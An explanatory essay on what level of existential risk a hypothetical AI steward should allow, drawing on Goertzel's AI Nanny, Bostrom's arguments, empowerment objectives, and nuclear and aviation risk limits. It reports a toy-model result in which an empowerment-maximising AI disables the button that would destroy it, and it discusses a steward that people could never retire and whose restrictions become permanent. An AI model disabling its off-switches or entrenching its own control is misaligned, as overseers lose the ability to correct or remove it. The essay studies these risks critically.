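# How much existential risk a protective AI steward should tolerate

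## What an AI steward is and how existential risk is counted

An AI steward is a powerful AI system with the task and authority to protect humanity, including by blocking dangerous activities. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from the study of existential risk, which is the chance that humanity goes extinct or suffers a permanent, drastic loss of its potential. Some new technologies could raise that chance while also curing diseases and making people richer, so a steward would have to decide how much risk to allow in exchange for progress. Proposed answers differ widely. Some philosophers put reducing risk before almost everything else. Nuclear and aviation regulators set numerical limits on the chance of a serious accident, and a steward could similarly adopt a fixed yearly limit. Economists weigh the danger against higher living standards, and others would accept a good deal of risk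 because people die while progress is delayed.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched an early version of such a system. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a large force of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to pursue them. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

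Goertzel expects a "singularity", a point at which technology advances very rapidly and the outcome becomes radically uncertain. The Nanny would delay it while people work out how to bring it about well. His argument has four empirical premises: people cannot halt technological development; technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage; humans are losing the ability to watch for such threats; and a Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would reliably launch a good singularity. He adds a moral premise, that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology would be undesirable.

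Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute the claim that a Nanny is easier to build. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, they argued that programming a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a superintelligence that is friendly to humans. If they are right, building a Nanny would avoid few of those problems, and its builders would still need to tell it how much risk to allow.

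The 2011 design does not address that point. Its moral premise makes the Nanny give up control after a fixed period of 200 years. Goertzel calls this figure somewhat arbitrary and suggests that if the hard problems remain unsolved by then, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would forestall the singularity forever. Setting a handover date does not determine which technologies the Nanny should permit before then.

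### Why a steward might never stop restricting people

The simplest instruction would be to minimise existential risk. A steward with that goal alone would rank policies only by their risk. If a worldwide ban on some line of research would lower the risk from one in a billion to one in two billion, the steward would choose the ban, however many cures it prevented. It would not ban everything, because asteroids and supervolcanoes would still threaten the world, and it would have reason to encourage work on deflecting asteroids. But it would never approve an activity just because it makes lives better. Hardly anything people do carries exactly zero risk, so the steward would always have something left to forbid, and its goal sets no level of risk that is low enough.

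One possible remedy is to reward the steward for keeping people's options open, so that every ban counts against it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, use a similar objective for robots. They define empowerment as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what it later perceives, or roughly how much difference its choices can make. A dead agent has no empowerment, so designers don't need a separate penalty for death. In the paper's example, an agent that maximises empowerment may prefer to stand at the edge of a cliff, where it has the option of jumping, even if it never jumps. If random disturbances might push it over, however, it moves back from the edge to protect its empowerment. Salge and Polani had individual robots and people in mind, but extinction would end everyone's empowerment at once. An untested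 technology is much like the cliff edge, because it may give people new options but could also accidentally end them all.

How much this leads a steward to favour survival depends on how the steward adds up people's options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a formula that can be used to work out an example. A person who can reach any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power, and the formula is designed to give most weight to the people and moments with the least power. When its three aversion parameters are all set to 1, the AI system in effect tries to minimise the sum of 1/*k* over people and years, with later years discounted.

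Suppose everyone alive has a million reachable goals, and count the dead as having one, namely whatever happens. Each living person then adds a millionth to the yearly sum, and each dead person adds 1. A technology that multiplied everybody's options without limit could improve a person's score by at most a millionth. Assuming gains and losses last equally long, the steward would reject that technology if its chance of killing everyone exceeded one in a million. It would also halve everybody's options to remove a risk of that size. If people had only a thousand goals each, the threshold would be one in a thousand. The steward therefore accepts less risk when people already have more options, and a stronger aversion to inequality lowers the threshold further.

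Heitzig and Potham expect that their system would give people the means to harm themselves only if it believed they would most probably not do so, and that it would be even more reluctant to give them the means to harm others. They have not formally analyzed this. They do prove that in a toy model where the system can disable its own off-switches, for most settings it disables the button that destroys it, because people would lose its help for good if they pressed it. It leaves a pause button working unless people are too likely to press one of the buttons or its help is too valuable. If the makers of such a steward set its risk tolerance too low, they could not count on being able to remove it later.

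The same objective can also lead an AI to free people. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a simulated robot five times on an earlier version of it, and each time the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the human's way. That test involved no choice between freedom and survival, though, and the tilt appears only where the two conflict.

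A count of people's options can also leave out why they want those options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options might interfere with that decision. People may likewise want progress for reasons that no count of options captures, and may be willing to accept some risk for it.

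### How to count the risk

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, the philosopher Toby Ord counts as existential both human extinction and the other ways humanity could permanently lose its entire potential. One of these is permanent disempowerment, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes as a state in which people remain numerous and perhaps prosperous, but lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic means of getting it back. Both losses have to occur, so machines taking over people's work is not enough. A steward that nobody could ever overrule or retire would come close to meeting this definition, so a count of existential risk has to include the danger from the steward itself. Goertzel raises the case in which someone notices a fatal flaw in the Nanny shortly after launch, too late to undo it, and replies only "Oops."

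Annual risk is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given year, provided none has happened before. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one such catastrophe over a whole stretch of time. If the annual risk stays at *r*, humanity survives one year with probability 1 − *r*, and it survives *n* years with probability

$$(1-r)^n$$

The cumulative risk is whatever remains, $1-(1-r)^n$. When the risk changes from year to year, one multiplies the separate yearly chances of survival instead. For four constant levels of annual risk, the chances of surviving are these:

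| Annual risk | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 0.0045% | effectively 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 36.8% | effectively 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.0% |

The same percentages recur along the diagonals because, for small annual risks, the total risk depends only on the annual risk multiplied by the number of years. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to less than 1% over a human lifetime, but it gives humanity less than a 50% chance of lasting 10,000 years. At any constant annual risk above zero, the probability of catastrophe approaches 100% as the years increase. This is why one proposed kind of limit, a risk budget, caps the total risk across all years instead of the risk in each year.

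The formula fits state risks, such as those from asteroids and standing nuclear arsenals, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts. Humanity runs a transition risk once, when it moves from one situation to another, for example by launching a new technology. A launch with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe lowers the chance of survival about as much as a century at 1 in 10,000 a year. But ten more years with nuclear arsenals add ten years of risk, while ten more years of preparing for a launch add nothing to the danger of the launch itself and might reduce it.

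### Two baselines

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6. At a constant annual rate, that is $1-(5/6)^{1/100}$, about 0.18% a year or 1 in 550. He estimated the risk at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, and he repeats these figures in the 2024 talk. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports his estimate for all natural causes together as 1 in 10,000 for the century. The yearly figure is better read as a conversion of units than as a forecast for any particular year, because AI makes up so much of the total and much of the AI risk is plausibly transition risk.

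If every century were as dangerous as this one, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years and about 1 chance in 80 million of lasting ten thousand. Ord thinks this is avoidable and argues for working towards what he calls existential security, a condition in which humanity has reduced the risk and keeps it low.

In the 2024 talk, Ord discussed whether his estimates had changed but gave no new ones. The old ones are rounded, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and in his words "none of them have moved that far." He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, and he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. One of his considerations about AI was that language models are not inherently agents. That consideration is weaker now that leading models routinely work as agents. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*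 quotes his caveat that the estimates show the right order of magnitude but are not precise, and some critics doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities even that well.

The other baseline is inferred from how long humans have survived. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They assume a constant natural extinction rate and reject rates that would make such long survival too improbable. Humanity would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years at an annual rate of 1 in 14,000, and about one chance in ten at 1 in 87,000. They conclude that the true annual rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo* tightens the bound to about 1 in 870,000.

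These figures are upper bounds, and the real rate could be far lower. Ord's own estimate for natural causes works out to roughly 1 in a million a year, just below the tightest bound. Only a species that survived can look back on its record, which could bias the method, but the three researchers think this is unlikely to affect their bounds. The method also can't show that the risk from engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or AI is low, because people faced none of these for nearly all of those 200,000 years.

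By Ord's estimates, the present annual existential risk is about 1,800 times the natural risk. Almost all of it therefore comes from human activity, and a steward could block that part. Even if it blocked all of this human-caused risk, the natural risk would remain until somebody built defences against it.

### The question in exact form

A limit of "one in a million" means little unless we know whether it applies to each year or to all time, and to one activity or to everything people do. Ten thousand activities that each add a one-in-a-million risk per year would together add about 1% a year, more than five times Ord's figure for the present total. The limit also has to apply to the difference in risk between allowing an activity and banning it, because a ban can carry its own risks.

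Let $R_1$ be the cumulative existential risk if the steward allows an activity, and $R_0$ the cumulative risk over the same period if it blocks the activity. When $R_1 - R_0$ is negative, even a steward that cares only about minimising risk allows the activity. The disagreement is about how large $R_1 - R_0$ can be before the steward should block an activity that adds risk but also brings something people want.

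## The view that reducing existential risk comes before speed

On one view, a steward should allow an activity only if $R_1 - R_0$ is almost zero. The best-known argument for this view, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starts with an apparent reason to hurry.

### The price of delay

Stars radiate most of their energy into empty space. A civilization that settled other star systems could use that energy to support worthwhile lives, and the later it starts, the less energy remains. Bostrom calls this loss astronomical waste. To estimate it, he assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, contains about $10^{13}$ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform $10^{42}$ operations per second, while a human brain performs perhaps $10^{17}$. If simulated people can have experiences like ours, the supercluster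 could support about $10^{38}$ of them at once. If each life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay means about $10^{38}$ fewer lives, or about $10^{29}$ fewer for each second of delay.

A second estimate leaves out simulated people. With ten billion biological humans around an average star, the supercluster would hold $10^{23}$ people, and each second of delay would mean more than $10^{13}$ fewer lives. Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living. His argument also works for someone who values things other than happiness, such as friendship, character or beauty, so long as they don't value a good life less because many others exist or because it comes later.

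Bostrom concludes that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four," even though, on these numbers, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost anything else a philanthropist could achieve. His reason is that an existential catastrophe would lose all or nearly all of the future, while a delay would lose only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. He therefore concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

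Bostrom doesn't say exactly how long a future he has in mind, but 10 million years is 1% of a billion years. A billion years contain about $3 \times 10^{16}$ seconds, so at $10^{29}$ lives per second that future holds about $3 \times 10^{45}$ lives. One percentage point of risk is therefore equivalent to $3 \times 10^{43}$ lives. A year's delay loses $3 \times 10^{36}$, or 10 million times fewer. The biological estimate divides all these numbers of lives by $10^{16}$ and leaves the ratio between risk and delay unchanged. A reader can therefore reject the assumption of simulated people and still accept this ratio, because it depends on how long the future lasts and not on how many people live in it.

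A little algebra shows why the figure is "over" 10 million. Let $P$ be humanity's chance of reaching this future, $T$ the future's length in years, and $\Delta$ the amount by which a delay of $d$ years raises that chance. The delay breaks even when

$$(P+\Delta)(T-d) = PT, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{\Delta T}{P+\Delta}$$

Since $P + \Delta$ cannot exceed 1, the longest delay worth accepting is at least $\Delta T$. For a billion-year future, that is 10 million years for a gain of one percentage point in the chance of survival. If the delay raised that chance from 49% to 50%, up to 20 million years would be worth accepting.

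### When another year stops being worthwhile

Bostrom sums up his advice to utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!" A steward that followed this literally would never stop restricting people. His figures imply something less severe, though his paper does not work it out. Setting $d$ to one year in the formula and solving for $\Delta$ shows that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts existential risk by more than about $P/T$, which for a billion-year future is at most about 1 in a billion.

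Even a view that puts safety first implies a point at which a steward should stop reducing existential risk. Suppose a steward bans a line of research to lower the risk from one in a billion to one in two billion. If the ban also delayed the settlement of space by a year, the delay would lose about twice as much value as the lower risk gained, and the steward should lift the ban.

That point depends on how long the future is assumed to last. The figures below come from the same formula, assuming humanity is otherwise almost certain to survive. Only the 10-million-year figure is Bostrom's.

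| Length of the future | Delay worth accepting to cut risk by 1 percentage point | Risk cut that justifies one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1 in a billion |
| 1 trillion years | 10 billion years | 1 in a trillion |

The last row probably overstates how patient a steward should be, because the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that a civilization starting today could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies and that it loses about three of them for every year it waits, or one part in 5 billion of the volume. He therefore reckons that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves humanity's chance of setting out by 1 in 5 billion. If the value of the future depends on how many galaxies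 people reach, this loss adds to the lost time, and even an endless future would not push the threshold for a year's delay below 1 in 5 billion. The calculation assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord had already used the same figure in *The Precipice* to argue against a "grand strategy of haste."

An invented example shows how the exchange rate would apply to a steward in charge of one dangerous technology. Launching it today carries a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, and every decade of preparation halves that chance but also delays the settlement of space. With a billion-year future, the steward should wait about 194 years, until another year would reduce the risk by less than one in a billion, and then allow the launch at a remaining risk of about 1 in 70 million. With a million-year future the wait falls to about 94 years,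 and with a trillion-year future it rises to about 294, leaving aside the receding galaxies. Making the future a thousand times longer adds only a century because the early decades of preparation remove nearly all the danger. If preparation stopped helping after 30 years, the steward should stop waiting then, whichever row of the table it believed. The example leaves out the risk of other catastrophes during the wait.

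### Where the exchange rate fails

The rate of 1 in a billion accounts only for the delay to settlement. A ban on a cancer drug might not delay the settlement of space at all, although it would harm people living now. Their welfare counts for very little in Bostrom's sum. On his biological estimate, a billion-year future contains $10^{32}$ years of human life, and the eight billion people alive today live $8 \times 10^9$ of them each year. Even if a ban made a year worthless to everyone alive, the steward should impose it to remove a risk of 1 in $10^{22}$. If the ban also delayed settlement by an hour, that delay would outweigh all the harm to people living now, and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 9 trillion. There is therefore a level of risk below which the steward should stop imposing bans, but it is far too low to help people get most of what they want from progress.

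It is also unclear whether delay does any harm. The calculation so far assumes that humanity's end has a fixed date, so a year lost at the start is never regained. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord contrasts this with a future whose end depends on progress, for instance because people eventually invent something that kills them or use up their resources. Speeding everything up by a year would then bring the end forward by a year, and humanity would lose a year at its present quality of life. If everything slowed down by a year instead, people would gain a year like the present one and lose nothing later. A steward that expected this kind of ending would see no harm from delay to weigh against the risk, so it would no longer have a stopping point. Ord does not try to settle which kind of ending is more likely. He considers a shift in all kinds of progress at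 once, but a steward that blocked only the fatal invention would do much better than one that slowed everything equally.

Discounting future lives weakens the case for putting safety before speed. Bostrom thinks his conclusion can survive some discounting, but the rate has to be tiny. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, a year's delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth only a year's wait. For a one-in-a-million reduction in risk to justify a year's delay, the discount rate can be no higher than 0.0001% a year. A constant annual risk that nobody could remove would have much the same effect, because it would shorten the expected future. Critics of the argument doubt that risk will ever fall low enough for humanity to expect to survive a billion years.

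This argument also assumes the impersonal view, on which lives that would exist only if humanity survives count in full. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also considers someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For that person, extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. Speed matters too if some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settled future, since old age could kill them first. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom returned to the interests of existing people and was much more willing to accept risk.

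### Maxipok

Bostrom also expressed the priority of safety as a rule of thumb, which he named maxipok in *Existential Risks* (2002), a year before *Astronomical Waste*, and restated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Under this rule, people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome," which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't specify how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Donors are unlikely to face a choice that depends on one part in a billion, so they can safely round the loss from a year's delay down to zero.

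A steward that took maxipok as its goal would be in a different position, because it could make such choices continually and for everyone. It could not forbid space settlement forever, since that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential and so be an existential catastrophe. But it would have no reason to lift a ban in any particular year if waiting another year would reduce risk at all, because maxipok counts a year's delay as no loss. The same would hold the following year, and so on until waiting no longer reduced risk. Counting each year's delay as a loss of even one part in a billion would give the steward a reason to stop waiting.

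### Futures that are neither good nor worthless

Maxipok's second omission is that it treats every outcome without a catastrophe as equally OK. This may lead to a loss far greater than a billionth. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that many choices could make the future permanently better or worse without causing or preventing a catastrophe.

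They split the effect of an action into two parts. Let $P_b$ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does nothing special, and $K_b$ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action $x$ changes these to $P_x$ and $K_x$, and the total change in expected value is

$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

The first term is the gain from a lower risk. The second, which maxipok leaves out, is the change in how well things go if humanity survives.

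In Forethought's main example, small terrorist groups can make bioweapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a future in which humanity survives without this government has a value of 1, and other risks are ignored, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The first term of the formula, the gain from lower extinction risk, is +0.01, and the second, the loss from a less valuable future, is −0.05. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice because it reduces existential risk. In expected value, it would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

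Ignoring the second term would be harmless if nearly all possible futures were either very good or close to worthless, with nothing in between that anyone could influence. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom has suggested that many civilizations that start out good enough might gradually converge on the best path, which would support something like Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controlled the world might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind.

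Another possible reason is that there is a limit to how good the future can be. Hardly anyone would give up a guarantee of a hundred billion people living happy, free and peaceful lives on an unspoiled Earth for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If the best possible future is only a little better than that world, most civilizations that survive might get close to the limit. But suffering does not seem to have a limit. A hell ten times as large is plausibly about ten times as bad, so bad futures would still vary enormously, and making them less bad could do a great deal of good.

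Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources were a thousand times better than nearly every other likely use, because any future that missed it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence on this is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, which suggests that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests a narrower range. MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic but point out that different groups could divide the resources of space. If one group used 30% of them in the best way and the others wasted theirs, the future would have about 30% of its possible value.

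This last point seems to be the strongest objection to Dichotomy, because it allows for intermediate futures even if the extreme claim about value is true. The point is weaker if thousands of groups share space, because their successes and failures would then average out to about the same total no matter what anyone did today.

### Restrictions that never end

None of this would matter much if later generations could undo every mistake short of catastrophe. But Forethought's paper puts the chance that some values, institutions or division of power become effectively permanent this century at least as high as the chance of extinction. This could happen through space settlement, because distance may make star systems so easy to defend that their first owners keep them indefinitely. It could also happen through artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.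 Human rulers die and their successors change course, but an AI system ordered to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not changed.

That comes close to describing an AI steward. A steward needs stable goals and worldwide reach to do its job, and both would help it keep its restrictions in place after the danger had passed. A short term of office does not remove the problem. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who seizes power for ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and in that time gets the AI needed to rule forever. The makers of a steward could similarly intend a temporary pause but end up determining who holds power afterwards.

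Even a small permanent loss can equal a very long delay. A lasting loss of 5% of the value of a billion-year future equals 50 million years of delay. A steward that blocks a technology for 200 years, and delays settlement by just as long, loses 1 part in 5 million of that value. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the restrictions never end and lower the value of the future by 5%, the expected loss from that chance is 1 part in 20,000, or 250 times the loss from the delay. A steward that counted only the years of delay would therefore miss nearly all of the expected loss from its restrictions.

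Defenders of maxipok have a good answer to the worst version of this problem. Existential risk already includes the danger that a steward freezes civilization permanently, so anyone following maxipok has to count that danger in $R_0$, the risk when the steward blocks the activity. Maxipok still misses permanent losses too small to count as drastic, like the 5% in the world-government example. A defender can say that such losses are rare in practice, because an arrangement powerful enough to shape the entire future will usually either ruin it or leave people free to repair it. The 5% is also a number chosen for a thought experiment. But the people in that thought experiment cannot repair the damage, and neither could people under a steward they could not retire.

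The defenders' other reply is that it is much easier for rival governments to agree that the world should not end than to agree on what values should guide it. A steward told to make the long-term future as good as possible would have to choose those values itself, and it would have the power to impose them. Widening its goal in this way could therefore bring about the kind of permanence that worries MacAskill and Assadi.

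This is a strong reason not to let a steward steer humanity's values, but it doesn't justify letting the steward ignore the chance that its own bans become permanent. Forethought's paper recommends, among other measures, clauses that make major international laws lapse unless governments renew them. A steward's restrictions could lapse in the same way unless people chose to extend them. The smaller the risk a ban removes, the more reliable this arrangement would have to be. If a ban removes a one-in-a-million risk but would destroy 5% of the future's value by becoming permanent, the steward should impose it only when the chance of permanence is below 1 in 50,000. If permanence would destroy nearly all of the future's value, that chance has to be below one in a million. Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again whenever its 200 years run out, which would make either standard harder to meet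 because each new term is another chance for the restrictions to become permanent.

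## The view that a fixed yearly limit should be taken from nuclear and aviation safety

Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay depends on how long humanity's future would last, which nobody knows. A steward could do without that number if it followed a fixed yearly limit, as nuclear and aviation regulators do. It would allow any activity whose added risk, $R_1 - R_0$, stayed below the limit in each year, even where a ban could make people slightly safer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has suggested a limit of about 1 in 100 million a year for the risk that AI causes human extinction. The existing industrial limits apply to much smaller things, such as one person's risk of death, damage to one reactor or one kind of failure in an aircraft, so anyone who borrows a number from them has to check its units.

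### The American safety goals

American law requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear accidents but doesn't define the term. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, quotes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) standard, which is reasonable assurance of protection, "not the elimination of all risk." The NRC therefore has to decide how much risk may remain.

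Engineers suggested numerical limits before they had a good way to check them. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, there was no method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. In 1973, government staff had suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). In 1976, the government's reactor safety advisers proposed the same limit for accidents about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

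After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, two official inquiries urged the NRC to state its aims more clearly. It published a proposal in 1982, a trial policy in 1983 and a final policy in 1986. The final policy has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be small and no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives go with these goals:

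- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

In absolute terms, that is about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and about 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer.

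The NRC chose the 0.1% figure because it judged that people would find it reassuring. It reasoned that at this level a plant's neighbours would have no special reason for concern, and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many in the industry thought 1% more appropriate.

The best-known American figure is a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year on accidents that severely damage a reactor's core. The NRC included it in the 1983 trial version of its policy but dropped it in 1986, though people often link it with the 1986 policy. The NRC brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging its rules on accident prevention. Two arguments had led to the number. The safety advisers doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than this, because of sabotage, earthquakes and the chance of several failures at once.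 The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only once in several decades across all the reactors it expected. If the world had 400 reactors that each just met the benchmark, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years.

The 1986 policy also proposed that large releases of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff then spent several years trying to define a large release. In 1993 they reported that any definition would make this guideline several powers of ten stricter than the two health objectives, and the Commission let them stop working on one.

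The NRC also changed what it expected of plants that already met the goals. Under the 1982 proposal, a plant would have kept reducing risk below the limits wherever this cost no more than $1,000 per person-rem averted, a unit of the combined radiation dose to everyone exposed. The 1983 version required no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the objectives. A steward following the 1982 rule would keep restricting people after meeting its limit, as long as the burden on them was small enough, while one following the 1983 rule would stop at the limit.

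The NRC uses its goals to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough, and it licenses each plant by checking compliance with those rules. In 2023 its staff submitted a draft rule that would have required new kinds of reactor to meet the 0.1% objectives. White reports that the commissioners rejected that requirement and that one of them proposed letting applicants define their own measure of risk. A steward with a fixed limit would use it to decide individual cases, which the NRC has declined to do with its own goals.

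### Britain's three bands

In Britain the numbers grew out of a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear plant at Sizewell. Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk for public discussion. HSE then published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which distinguishes between tolerable and acceptable risks. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit but want it kept under review and reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

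HSE sorts risks into three bands on this basis. It refuses a risk that is too great, and it asks for no further precautions when a risk is small enough. Between these levels, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable." Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain that operators have typically done enough when any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. They report that for nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

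By HSE's rounded figures, the average person in Britain had a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a traffic accident in a given year, a 1 in a million chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home, and about a 1 in 10 million chance of being killed by lightning. The upper boundary is therefore about as high as the risk on the roads, which people live with but try to reduce, and the lower one is close to the risks that most people ignore.

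HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended this scheme beyond the nuclear industry in 2001, and HSE said in 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, operators in the top band must cut the risk "almost irrespective of cost." In the middle band, they must make a site-specific case, with more detail for higher risks. In the bottom band, they can usually rely on established good practice.

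A person's yearly risk can be the same whether a plant kills 100 people in one accident or one person in each of 100 accidents. Britain's nuclear inspectors have a separate target for accidents that would kill 100 people or more, either at once or eventually. At any one site, the chance of such an accident should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million. In 1980 the American safety advisers proposed giving large accidents even more weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so an accident with 100 deaths would count as about 250. The NRC's 1986 objectives contain no such weighting.

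A steward could copy the British bands by banning whatever falls in the top band and ignoring whatever falls in the bottom one, but it would still have to weigh risks against benefits in the middle band. HSE also holds that the people who bear a risk, and not only experts, should have a say in whether it is tolerable. A steward that set the limits on its own would violate that principle even if it used HSE's numbers.

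### One in a billion per flight-hour

According to Koessler and colleagues, failures in American aviation that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should be rarer than one per billion flight-hours. The usual derivation starts from the record of older airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner's systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 different ways. Dividing one per 10 million hours by 100 gives one per billion hours.

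The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure in each hour of flight. An aircraft that flew nonstop for a year, or 8,760 hours, would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of suffering a particular catastrophic failure. If it had 100 possible failures, each at the limit, the chance of at least one would be about 1 in 1,140 a year. That is about half the present annual existential risk of 1 in 550 that Ord's estimates imply. One in a billion looks far stricter than the nuclear limits mainly because it is a risk per hour. Converted to a yearly risk, the limit for one kind of failure falls within the middle band of the British scheme.

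### Russell's two justifications

Russell testified on December 2, 2025, before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. As quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he argued that the risk of extinction from advanced AI should be no higher than the background risk from "asteroids and so on." He thought that humanity would accept a level closer to 1 in 100 million a year as reasonable, and that nothing AI experts or company heads had told people suggested the real risk was anywhere near that low.

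The figure fits asteroids well. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in a million per century, or 1 in 100 million a year. His estimate for all natural risks together is 100 times higher, mainly because of supervolcanoes. If "and so on" includes supervolcanoes, Russell's argument supports a limit of 1 in a million a year instead.

It is also unclear why a natural risk should set the standard for a risk that people choose to create. People live with asteroids because they can't yet remove the danger completely, and an equal risk from AI would double the total. The NRC's much stricter approach allows a nuclear plant to add only 0.1% to the risks that its neighbours already face, and 0.1% of the asteroid risk would be 1 in 100 billion a year. But Russell's number has a precedent in reactor safety. According to the NRC, Chauncey Starr of the Electric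 Power Research Institute proposed in 1981 that designers aim for a risk of 1 in 100 million a year to each person, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone runs from natural hazards. A hundredth of Ord's figure for natural existential risk is also 1 in 100 million a year.

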